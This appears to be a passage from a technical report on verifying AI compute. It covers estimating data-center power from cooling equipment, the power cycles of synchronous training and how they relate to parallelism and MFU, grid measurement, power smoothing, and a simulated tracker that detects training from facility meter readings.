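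Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, the results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That range makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. For a site outside that data, a better guide is its broader estimate that IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that range is about 70 to 140 megawatts.

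Misidentifying cooling equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. The model also doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious external fans, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat.

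Small AI sites are hard to identify because their cooling equipment is ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5–10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of towers would be unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings under roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site would use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

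Satellite images show the capacity of the cooling equipment but not how much of it the site is using, and they show little about the chips. Epoch AI generally infers chip type from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site in operation by the second quarter of 2025 uses NVIDIA B200s.

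The assumption about chip generation can matter more than the cooling estimate. Epoch AI projects that Google Omaha's IT power will rise from 237 megawatts to 395 by the third quarter of 2028, a factor of 1.7, while its computing capacity grows by a factor of 4.5. The rest of the projected growth comes from newer chips, and counting cooling fans doesn't reveal which chips are installed.

Power caps may also make chip counts less reliable. NVIDIA advises operators to size the cooling at the racks for the GPUs' highest power setting, but the building's water loop for a lower, more efficient one. It estimates that coordinating power across a site this way could fit up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit. Epoch AI usually estimates chip counts by dividing IT power by the chips' full design power, so it would undercount the GPUs at such a site.

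### A check on the power meter

Coolant readings add little information about utilization or duration when a verifier already has trustworthy power data. They respond more slowly than an electrical meter and are usually less accurate. They are most useful when the verifier doubts the power data, because the heat from any unreported computing still has to leave the building.

If an operator reports an IT load of 10 megawatts but the coolant and exhaust air carry away 12, either an instrument is wrong or the servers are using more power than reported. Servers produce heat wherever their electricity comes from, so the comparison also covers those running on batteries or on-site generators while the grid meter shows a drop. Measuring at the coolant distribution units (CDUs) is better than measuring at the building's outer loop, where stored cold water could make the heat appear at a different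 time from the computing that produced it.

The check needs careful calibration, because even Frontier's heat and power readings differ by about a quarter. The verifier could measure the ratio of the two readings under supervision and watch for later changes. Even if calibration reduced the error to 5%, a site with 100 megawatts of IT load could leave 5 megawatts unaccounted for, enough for 36 GB300 racks with about 2,600 GPUs.

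The power and cooling records also have to be independent. CDU readings pass through the operator's building-management software, so an operator able to falsify the power data might be able to falsify the cooling data too. A verifier could instead attach its own ultrasonic flow meters and thermometers to the outside of the pipes, which requires access to the building but not to the servers.

Baker and colleagues include a chip's temperature and the available cooling among the measurements a verifier might use to estimate operations per joule, since heat limits how fast a chip can run and affects how much power it wastes. They caution that the estimate might leave several possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. The operator would then have to show that it had the results of one of those possible computations.

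Baker and colleagues would determine a chip's peak performance more directly, by comparing the chip with known reference chips or taking it apart and scanning its layers. Inspectors who are already inside the building to install flow meters could identify the chips' generation far more reliably by examining a random sample than by measuring the water's temperature.

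## What synchronized power swings say about parallelism

Unlike coolant readings, electrical readings taken several times a second can often show the rise and fall in power over a single training step. This cycle is large at a site devoted to one training run, and its length and shape depend partly on how the operator has divided the work among the chips.

### Why thousands of chips rise and fall together

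Because the chips in a synchronous run wait for one another, they all stop and restart computing at nearly the same moment. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA describe the effect in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). A GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes, and can fall close to idle while it exchanges gradients or saves a checkpoint. These swings add up across a job, so the total swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs and can reach tens of megawatts within one data center.

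Their evidence includes a power trace from a large job on racks of H100 servers. Engineers look for repeating patterns in such a trace by breaking it into sine waves of different frequencies. Most of the variation in this one is between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds. But Jensen and colleagues based their trace, which dips every 22 seconds, on the same published data. One job can have several rhythms at once, and we can't tell from the trace alone which of them is the training step.

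At Meta's GB200 site, Ardestani and colleagues found that different GPUs and racks reached peak power milliseconds apart. These offsets barely smooth a power cycle that lasts a second or more.

Estimates of how far power falls depend on whether they include the whole server or only its GPUs. Jensen and colleagues report an 80% drop on an H100 within milliseconds, and estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs could fall from 35 megawatts to 7. The 35-megawatt figure works out to 700 watts per GPU, which leaves out the rest of the server. Processors, fans and network equipment keep drawing power while the GPUs wait. If a server draws 0.97 kilowatts per GPU in training, an 80% fall in GPU power alone lowers the server's draw by about 58%.

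*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models a cluster's power as a square wave that switches between full load and idle. This may overstate the swings because, according to the paper, real chips stay above idle while they communicate, and uneven timing blurs the cycle.

### The Ko and Zhu model

The most detailed public model of the cycle comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether training could set off oscillations across a power grid. No measurements from the newest sites were public, so Ko and Zhu took their parameters from studies of individual GPUs and servers, supercomputer records and reports on grid disturbances.

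In their model, each run alternates between high-power computing and low-power synchronization at its own pace, with random variation in the length and power of every step.

| Parameter | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average fall in power between the phases | 30% | 80% |

For a whole site, they assume that one large training run accounts for 90% of the AI load and that smaller training and fine-tuning jobs make up the rest. They call this split an educated estimate.

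Ko and Zhu's 30% fall is about half the 58% derived from the H100 figures. In the cluster of 16,384 H100s that draws 16 megawatts in training, a 30% fall would be a swing of 4.8 megawatts, and an 80% fall in GPU power would be a swing of 9.2 megawatts. The two figures could both be right for different runs, because the size of the swing depends on how much computing continues during communication.

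Ko and Zhu compared their curves with published traces and asked researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta to review the curves. The reviewers found the behavior highly consistent with their experience, which supports the general shape of the model more than its specific numbers. The cadence of about 1 Hz is especially uncertain, because Chaudhary and colleagues assume a three-second cycle, and Choukse and colleagues say power drops can come tens of seconds apart, depending on job size.

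### What each form of parallelism should do to the load curve

No published study has inferred a run's parallelism strategy from facility meter readings. Researchers have measured how some aspects of the strategy affect power on single servers. For others, they have measured only waiting time, not power. The remaining links between strategy and power are based on modeling or conjecture.

| Feature of the run | Likely effect on total power | Status |
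|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel copies combine their gradients | All chips dip together once per step | Measured on production racks and four-GPU servers, modeled for whole sites |
| Different GPUs hold different layers | GPUs peak in turn, and the total is lower | Measured on four-GPU servers |
| A pipeline fills and empties | Power rises and falls gradually at the ends of a step | Waiting time measured, effect on power conjectured |
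| GPUs merge results within a layer | A ripple too fast for a facility meter | Conjectured for training |
| Communication overlaps with computing | Shorter or shallower dips | Operators link the swings to communication without overlap, but the size of the effect is conjectured |
| The model routes tokens to different experts | Shorter, less regular cycles at lower power | Measured on four-GPU servers, conjectured for large clusters |

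The closest thing to a direct test is in *LLM-PowerTrace*, a dataset that includes 1,788 fine-tuning runs. In one comparison, Llama 2 13B was fine-tuned on four H100s in two ways, and each GPU's power was read about ten times a second. With data parallelism, the four power curves rose and fell together, so their sum had the same shape as each one. With consecutive layers on different GPUs, the peaks passed from one GPU to the next, and total power surged when the peaks of neighboring GPUs overlapped. Average power was higher with data parallelism. The cycle length was about the same in both cases, so a verifier who knew only the cycle length couldn't have told the two methods apart.

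The dataset also includes a measure of how well GPUs are synchronized. It divides the steepest changes in the server's total power by the sum of the steepest changes on each GPU. If the power of four GPUs rises by 100 watts each in the same second, the ratio is 400/400, or 1. If the increases happen one after another, it is 100/400, or 0.25. The measure needs a reading from every GPU, which a facility meter can't provide. Measurements of multi-server training and whole facilities are left for future work.

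Pipeline parallelism should leave a subtler mark. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and m equal slices of the batch, each stage works for m time slots out of m + p − 1:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

As the pipeline fills, its p stages start one after another, so total power should rise in p increments and later fall the same way. But very different pipelines can produce similar power readings. With 4 stages and 16 slices, the idle share is 3/19, or 16%. With 16 stages and 80 slices, it is 15/95, also 16%. In a six-second step, both would take about 0.95 seconds to fill. Their readings would differ only in the number of increments, 4 or 16, and ordinary variation between chips could obscure that difference.

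*FreeRide* (2024) measured a four-stage pipeline on four GPUs and found different kinds of idle periods at different stages. *A Flexible Programmable Pipeline Parallelism Framework for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) compared several schedules for the same models and found that computing time barely changed while waiting time differed noticeably. Chips draw less power while waiting, so the choice of schedule should affect the load curve, but both studies measured time, not power.

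Tensor parallelism works on a much shorter timescale. If GPUs merge their results every 2 milliseconds, any ripple in power repeats 500 times a second, and a meter that reads ten times a second would miss it. Jain and colleagues recorded an AMD GPU during inference and found that swings that were obvious in readings a millisecond apart disappeared in 50-millisecond averages. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports slower swings during inference. The GPUs in a tensor-parallel group changed power together when requests came and went, so these swings added up at the server.

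Overlapping communication with computing weakens the power swings and makes training more efficient. If a step has 4.2 seconds of computing followed by 1.8 seconds of communication, running 1.2 seconds of the communication during computing shortens the step from 6 seconds to 4.8 and raises MFU by a quarter. The dip in power then lasts only 0.6 seconds, and if it stays equally deep, the main sine wave in the load curve loses about half its size. Overlap has limits because, according to Choukse and colleagues, most data-parallel jobs still synchronize at the end of each step. Asynchronous training would remove that wait, but they note that it can harm the model's accuracy.

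Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *LLM-PowerTrace* compares two of Google's Gemma 4 models with similar total sizes, one with experts and one without. The mixture-of-experts model had shorter cycles, drew less power and followed a less regular pattern. Large training runs spread the experts across GPUs, which must then exchange tokens in every layer. If some experts receive more tokens than others, the GPUs that hold them would delay the rest and make the cycles less regular, though nobody has reported this effect from power-meter readings.

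Settings unrelated to parallelism also create repeating patterns in power draw. The fine-tuning jobs in *LLM-PowerTrace* often processed several small batches before each update. Each small batch produced a brief high-power forward pass and a longer backward pass, and each saved checkpoint caused a deeper drop in power. Changing the batch size or checkpoint interval therefore changes the load curve, even if the parallelism strategy stays the same.

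It is therefore unlikely that anyone could infer the parallelism strategy from a load curve. A facility meter shows the cadence, the depth of the dips and a rough shape, but the unknowns include the number of stages and slices, the amount of overlap, the speed of the network and the model itself. A verifier could more realistically use the curve to notice changes, and ask the operator what changed if its shape or cadence shifts abruptly mid-run.

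### From step time to MFU

The cadence is more useful when the verifier knows something about the run. With tokens per second written as tokens per step divided by step time, and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the MFU formula becomes:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per step) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × step time)

Suppose a training run uses the same model and cluster as Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,384 H100s. Suppose also that each step processes 16 million tokens and the meter shows a six-second cycle.

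1. Each step needs 6 × 405 billion × 16 million, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. At 989 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips have a combined peak of 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
3. At that rate, a step would take 2.4 seconds.
4. Dividing 2.4 by 6 gives an MFU of 40%.

Meter readings give only the step time, but they can give it precisely. Ten minutes contain 100 six-second cycles, so miscounting by one changes the MFU by 1% of its value. The other terms in the MFU calculation can be wrong by far more. Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the six-second cycle.

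| Changed assumption | MFU |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 24,576 chips | 27% |
| 8 million tokens per step | 20% |
| 8-bit numbers, with twice the peak rate | 20% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7% |
| A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second | 127% |

The last row is impossible because it would require a chip to exceed its peak rate. If an operator declared that combination, the verifier would know at least one of the figures was false. The other rows are physically possible, and the verifier can't use the cadence to distinguish between them.

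For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should count only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its MFU 18-fold.

The verifier also has to identify which repeating power pattern corresponds to a whole step. If the operator processed each batch in two halves, a verifier might mistake the three-second cycle of each half for the whole step and calculate an MFU of 80%. Treating a 22-second pattern, like the one in Jensen and colleagues' trace, as the step would give 11%.

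Calculating FLOP per joule requires fewer outside figures, because the meter also records power:

FLOP per joule = (6 × parameters × tokens per step) ÷ (IT power × step time)

The example cluster draws about 15.9 megawatts, so a six-second step uses 95 million joules and yields about 410 billion FLOP per joule. The verifier can calculate this without knowing the number of chips or their generation, but it needs the model's size and the tokens per step, and developers may not want to disclose either. With those two figures, the verifier could also calculate a run's total training compute by counting its power cycles.

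This can check whether an operator's declaration is consistent, but a careful operator could pass the check with false figures. For example, halving the declared parameter count and doubling the declared tokens per step leaves every result unchanged.

If nothing else about the run changes, MFU rises and falls in proportion to the cadence. For example, if MFU starts at 40% and the step time lengthens from 6 seconds to 6.3, MFU falls to about 38%. But doubling the batch size could nearly double the step time without reducing efficiency.

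A six-second cycle has a frequency of 0.17 Hz, well below Ko and Zhu's range for training. This matters for studies, such as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, that use the model to test whether a meter can detect training from the frequency of its power swings.

### Who can already record the cycle

Grid operators have instruments that can pick up the slower swings. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) summarizes a report by Novel Applications for Synchronized Power Instrumentation (NASPI) on how well those instruments work. The US Department of Energy, where Jenkins works, funds NASPI.

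The report describes phasor measurement units (PMUs), which many utilities already use to track voltage, current and frequency at important points on the grid. PMUs detect slow oscillations from large data centers very well, but they miss or distort fast ones, even at higher reporting rates, because their internal calculations filter the signal. Point-on-wave recorders preserve the fast oscillations by storing the electrical waveform itself, but streaming their data continuously would strain a utility's communications and storage. NASPI recommends using both.

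A training cadence of about 1 Hz or less should fall on the slow side of that divide. If a utility has a PMU near a large training site, its records may already show the run's cadence. Ko and Zhu cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. A PMU that covers several customers would mix their loads, but the training run might still be identifiable because few ordinary loads as large as a training site repeat about every second for weeks.

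The data center's own records may be worse. Ardestani and colleagues explain that the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. Averaging over one second erases a one-second cycle and removes about a third of a two-second one. It barely reduces a six-second cycle, but the system must log readings less than three seconds apart to capture it.

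Swings this large can also spread through the grid. In January 2019, an unstable power plant unit in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that stopped only when its operators shut the unit down. Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job's power draw could swing by much more. Ko and Zhu simulated seven 1-gigawatt data centers on a model of the western North American grid and found that the grid's frequency at distant generators oscillated with the same rhythm as the data centers' power draw.

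Learning about a training run from distant grid measurements would still be difficult. In the simulation, grid frequency followed the data centers' demand fairly closely when that demand swung at near 1 Hz. At lower frequencies, the grid's natural oscillations dominated, and a very large run's power would swing that slowly. The simulation also assumed that operators did nothing to smooth their load.

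A utility can record the timing of the power swings at the substation without entering the site, but a verifier needs the utility's cooperation to get the data.

### How power smoothing changes the load curve

Operators have reasons besides secrecy to remove the cycle. Turbine shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that repeats at one of them can build up damaging vibrations. Utilities therefore limit how fast a site's power may change and how much of its variation may fall in sensitive frequency bands. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as a typical band, which covers nearly every plausible rate at which a training cycle repeats.

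One remedy is built into NVIDIA's GB200 chip, which has settings that limit how quickly power can rise or fall and keep it above a minimum. When useful work draws less than the minimum, the chip deliberately uses extra power to make up the difference. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their production trace and found that the job used 10.5% more energy. Each GPU's power could still swing by about a fifth of its rating, because the minimum can't be set above 90% and the chip may briefly exceed its rating by 10%.

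Software can do a similar job by giving the chips useless arithmetic during the gaps. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and slows training by less than 5%. Meta's version runs all the time and backs off when it detects real work. Ardestani and colleagues report that it can draw nearly 800 watts on a GB200, that it slows training by less than 3%, and that it completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power curve. A curve that looks flat could still contain a faint regular cycle that a longer analysis might find.

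Batteries can smooth the load without wasting so much energy. Jensen and colleagues' prototype, EasyRider, stores energy beside the rack when the chips pause and releases it when they resume. Its control rule makes the power drawn from the grid follow the rack's power gradually. With an illustrative response time of ten seconds, power swings that repeat every second would reach the grid at under 2% of their original size, those that repeat every six seconds at about 10%, and those that repeat every 22 seconds at a third. Long training steps would therefore be easier to detect from the grid side of the battery than short ones.

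A battery at the substation protects the grid from power swings, but the swings still occur inside the building. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), controlling such a battery well enough to smooth training loads is still an open problem.

Sites with several jobs have a cheaper option. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their power peaks don't coincide. This would flatten the site's total power draw without changing each job's cycle. It can't help when a single run fills the site.

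A verifier can get around smoothing done by batteries, because a meter between the battery and the servers still records the full swing. If chip features or filler software do the smoothing, the chips themselves draw steadier power, so moving the meter doesn't help. The readings then show little about how far power drops during the communication phase or how long the phase lasts, which removes most of the clues about parallelism.

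Filler work also distorts efficiency estimates. If smoothing adds 10.5% to the example cluster's energy use, useful FLOP per joule falls from 410 billion to about 370 billion, while MFU stays the same as long as the steps don't slow down. A verifier who estimated compute from energy without knowing about the smoothing would overestimate useful compute by about a tenth. The verifier would need the operator's smoothing settings, and some way to confirm them, to interpret either the energy or the cadence.

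## Detecting training with a facility meter

An operator might declare that a site only runs finished models for users when its chips are training a large model. A meter at the site's supply could reveal the training by picking up the repeating power cycle of synchronous training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), using simulated power curves because they had no readings from a real site.

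### Training or inference

The verifier has to decide from five minutes of readings whether the site is running the inference that its operator declared or has replaced it with a training run. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs run beside the main job and share a tenth of the peak AI power. These small jobs have power cycles of their own, so the verifier has to find a strong cycle to conclude that the main job is training.

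The simulated training runs follow Ko and Zhu's model, in which the length of each step varies randomly by about 10% but the average cadence never changes. The team added a slow drift in the cadence around its average, because a real run can stay slow for a while when every chip has to wait for the slowest. It cites research in which overheated GPUs and congested network links slowed training by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

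Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so the team built its own model from three parts:

- Generating tokens causes random fluctuations at every frequency from 0.1 to 4 Hz. Serving software adds and removes requests at each step, so no regular cycle lasts.
- The size of these fluctuations rises and falls over about five seconds, to represent uneven use of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.
- Processing new prompts adds pulses of extra power, each a tenth of a second long, at random moments about 12 seconds apart on average.

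The team deliberately made these fluctuations large. At the frequencies it searched, inference power varied more in total than training power did. A verifier who measured only the amount of variation would therefore mistake inference for training. Training can be distinguished because most of its variation occurs at a single frequency.

### Following a drifting cadence

A spectrum shows how much of the variation in a signal occurs at each frequency. Training produces a narrow peak at its cadence, but if the cadence drifts during the five minutes, the peak smears across many frequencies. The team's remedy is a tracker, a type of program that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It computes many short spectra and follows the peak from one to the next:

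1. Subtract the average power, which leaves only the variation.
2. Cut the five minutes into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
3. Compute a spectrum for each frame, and keep the 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. They are 0.0625 Hz apart.
4. Compare the strength of each frequency with the median strength in the same frame.
5. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.
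6. Report training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score is:

V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ L(j, kⱼ) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

L(j, k) = ln S(j, k) − ln (median of S in frame j)

- N is the number of frames, here 36, and j is the number of a frame.
- kⱼ is the position of the path in frame j, counted along the 23 frequencies.
- S(j, k) is the strength of frequency k in frame j.
- L is the contrast. It is 0 for a frequency of median strength and 2.3 for one that is ten times as strong. Using the median keeps a general rise in power from looking like a cycle.
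- |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of positions the path moves between one frame and the next.
- λ is the penalty for each position moved. The team set it to 1.
- "max" means the highest value that any path can achieve. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but a method called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

Suppose the peak is ten times the median in every frame. If the peak stays at one frequency, the path that follows it scores 2.3. If the peak moves by one position between each frame and the next, 35 penalties reduce the score by 0.97 per frame, to 1.33. In inference, the strongest frequency changes at random, so a path either incurs large penalties by following it or has little contrast because it stays at one frequency. One simulated inference window scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

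### Detection rates over five minutes

The team set the threshold so that about 1% of inference windows would exceed it by chance, then scored 200 windows of training by an operator who wasn't trying to hide anything. The tracker detected all of them when the cadence's typical drift from its average was at most 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% at a typical drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz.

Tests that look for a peak at one fixed frequency did much worse. The better of two such tests detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. A 0.1 Hz drift is a tenth of a 1 Hz cadence, well within the slowdowns that the team cites from real clusters. The other test never detected more than 3% of runs, even with no drift. It works only if the cycle stays in phase for the whole five minutes, and the ordinary 10% variation between steps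 prevents that.

The team also calculated how well a nearly ideal test would do if it knew the exact average spectra of both kinds of load. That test detected every run at every level of drift, so the few runs that the tracker missed were distinguishable from inference in principle.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The team set the threshold so that two of 200 inference windows exceeded it. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to more than 3%.

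### What the meter must record

These results assume a meter that takes 20 instantaneous readings a second. The team then tried slower meters and meters that average each reading over a longer window.

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Share of training windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 0.94 |
| 1 | None | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1 second | 0.32 |
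| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

The tracker works with at least two readings a second and an averaging window of half a second or less, but two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter has no filter to remove frequencies too fast for its sampling rate. At that rate, a meter can properly capture only cycles slower than 1 Hz, and half of the simulated cadences are faster. These appear as aliases at lower frequencies, so a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker still finds it. Many real meters have a filter that would remove this cadence. A meter with the filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

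At one reading a second, the readings capture only frequencies up to 0.5 Hz, and most aliases fall below the search band. For example, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz. Only cadences of 0.5–0.7 Hz and 1.3–1.5 Hz appear between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz, the part of the search band that remains. These cadences make up 40% of the simulated range, roughly consistent with the detection rate of 0.33.

A one-second average fails because it erases a 1 Hz cycle and leaves only 11% of the swing at 0.9 Hz. Taking readings more often can't recover what the averaging has removed. Slower cycles keep more of their swing, so the tracker can still catch some of those runs.

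With one reading every two seconds, the highest detectable frequency is 0.25 Hz, which is below the search band. The tracker therefore gives training and inference the same score.

The equipment between the chips and the meter also affects detection. The team simulated equipment that weakens power swings near a particular frequency. Halving the swing lowered the detection rate by at most 0.02, but removing 90–100% of it at 1.0–1.2 Hz cut the rate to 0.45–0.63.

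Utilities' phasor measurement units are already fast enough. According to NASPI, they usually monitor a range of about 0.1–2 Hz, which includes the whole search band. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) mentions reporting rates of 30 or 60 readings a second. Meta's rack meters would not work, because they average over too long a period and log values too rarely.

### From five minutes to a full day

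A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. A verifier would have to combine the windows before accusing anyone. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a way to do this without deciding in advance how long to observe.

First, the verifier compares each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows. The result is p, roughly the share of those windows that score at least as high. The verifier then turns p into an evidence factor:

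evidence factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The factor is 1 when p is 0.25, 5 when p is 0.01 and about 35 when the window scores higher than all 5,000. The verifier multiplies the factors as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows in a row that score higher than all 5,000 give a product of about 1,250, which triggers an alarm after ten minutes.

At an honest site the factors average no more than 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. But the guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. A machine at a real site with its own steady rhythm for weeks could push up every score.

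The strongest concealment strategy the team tried went undetected in 13% of day-long runs, but in small-scale training it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The training model has some support, since engineers found Ko and Zhu's curves realistic. The team considered testing the tracker on a single A100, but a single card doesn't have to wait for others, and its cadence changed its power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. A proper test would need many GPUs training together behind an external meter. The team plans to run one but doesn't yet have the equipment.

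The inference model has had no comparable check. Vercellino and colleagues have published H100 readings frequent enough to compare with the model's 0.1–4 Hz fluctuations, at least for one server. Large sites probably fluctuate less than the model assumes, because it treats all inference as one system, whereas the fluctuations of many independent systems would partly cancel out. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, also expect smaller swings from inference, because fewer servers work in step. The greater danger is that real inference is more regular than the model assumes. A group of servers that only processes prompts, or one that works through a large batch of test questions, could repeat a cycle much like that of training.

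One record from a real site is encouraging. Vanfretti (2026) examined power swings from a data-center substation on the grid of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. The swings appeared after a power line went out of service and at first looked like grid instability, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. Cheerla puts the cycle at about 0.40 Hz, inside the tracker's search band. Grid-side instruments can therefore detect a data center's power cycles, but neither source establishes that the load was AI training.

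The search band is a more serious limitation for the largest runs. It covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, which excludes the six-second step used earlier to calculate MFU. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05–1 Hz for training swings, or cycles of 1 to 20 seconds. Much of that range is too slow for the tracker as tested.

The tracker might still detect some slow runs by accident. A load that switches sharply between two levels also contains sine waves at whole-number multiples of its main frequency, called harmonics. A six-second cycle has a harmonic at twice its main frequency, 0.33 Hz, which is just inside the band. If the chips compute for 70% of the cycle, that harmonic is more than half as strong as the main wave. But the team didn't test cadences this slow. A verifier who mistook the harmonic for the cadence would also calculate twice the true MFU.

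A verifier could also search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at 0.3 Hz. A frame would have to last 96 seconds to contain as many at 0.05 Hz, and five minutes would then hold only five frames. Since a frontier run lasts for weeks, the verifier could score an hour at a time instead.

Power smoothing hinders detection more at larger sites. According to Cheerla, the utility Southern Company limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts in any narrow frequency range between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Under Ko and Zhu's assumptions, a 100-megawatt training run would have a main wave of roughly 16 megawatts. If the limit applies to the size of that wave, the operator would have to remove about 40% of it, which should barely affect detection. For a 1-gigawatt run, the operator would have to remove about 94%, which could cut detection by about half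 in the simulations. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that the company Heron Power is developing equipment to manage the power fluctuations of NVIDIA's next servers, due in 2027.

The team didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely. With that much storage, a grid meter would record no cycle. But the storage would have to charge and discharge in step with the training, so a meter on its connection would still show the cycle.

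### Loads that look like training

Even a perfect recording of the cycle doesn't prove that a model is being trained. The team built three more elaborate detectors, each using several features of the power curve, and all three separated simulated training from inference without error. It then gave them five kinds of load that weren't training:

- a program that carries out every part of a training step and then discards the result
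- a program that computes gradients but never updates a model
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle
- a power controller that oscillates at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

Every detector classified all five as training in at least 97% of traces. Better software can't solve this problem, because a detector that measures only power can't distinguish two loads with the same power curve.

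The first load is mainly of theoretical interest, since an operator has little reason to imitate the activity it denies doing. The others could cause trouble for an honest operator. The team found a real example in an A100, whose power-management system produced an oscillation at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This oscillation should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different cards don't act together. Across 10,000 cards, the combined swing would be only about 100 times that of one card, while a synchronous training run would produce a swing 10,000 times that of one card.

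Physicists searching for gravitational waves keep lists of the frequencies their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches. The team suggests that a verifier do the same for each site, but the verifier would need access to the hardware to make the list. Dominion's experience suggests that this work can be difficult. Cheerla describes an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours, and the utility needed the facility owner to confirm that UPS units had caused it.

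If an agreement permits small training runs, detecting training isn't enough to show a violation. The verifier would also need to know the size of the run, and total energy use puts only loose bounds on that if the operator is dishonest.

### What else the readings disclose

A meter that is good enough for the tracker can show whether a site is training, and the path the tracker finds also estimates the cadence over time. The path's positions are 0.0625 Hz apart, or about 7% of a 0.9 Hz cadence, but averaging over many steps gives a much finer estimate. If individual steps vary by 10%, the average over an hour of one-second steps has an error of about 0.2%.

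That is precise enough to reveal the 1–2% daily change in training speed that Meta attributed to midday heat. As long as the batch size stays the same, a competitor could also follow changes in the run's MFU from hour to hour.

The cadence also makes interruptions easier to interpret. Any job on the site could cause a drop in total load, but if the training cycle disappears at the same time and later returns at the same cadence, the main run probably stopped and restarted. A two-minute stop would span about 15 frames, so it would be clear even at a site where the hourly load barely changed. Choukse and colleagues note that checkpoints and recovery from failures add their own power patterns, so the readings could also show how often the operator saves the run's progress. A change of cadence after a gap might mark the start of a different run.

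The share of each cycle that the chips spend computing, called the duty cycle, affects the relative strength of the harmonics. For a load that switches between two levels, Krajacic and colleagues give the size of each sine wave as:

Aₕ = (4 × P ÷ hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

Here h is 1 for the main wave and 2 for the second harmonic, P is half the difference between the two power levels, and D is the duty cycle. Dividing the second harmonic by the main wave removes P:

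A₂ ÷ A₁ = |cos(πD)|

A ratio of 0.59 therefore means that the chips compute for either 70% or 30% of each cycle, and 70% is far more likely in training. The verifier doesn't need to know how far the power falls or how many chips there are. But real power levels change gradually, which weakens the second harmonic and makes the duty cycle look closer to 50% than it is.

Measuring the duty cycle requires a better meter than detecting the training run does. At a cadence of 1 Hz, the second harmonic is at 2 Hz, and a meter that averages over half a second removes it entirely. The tracker would still find the run, but the formula would give a duty cycle of 50% whatever the true value.

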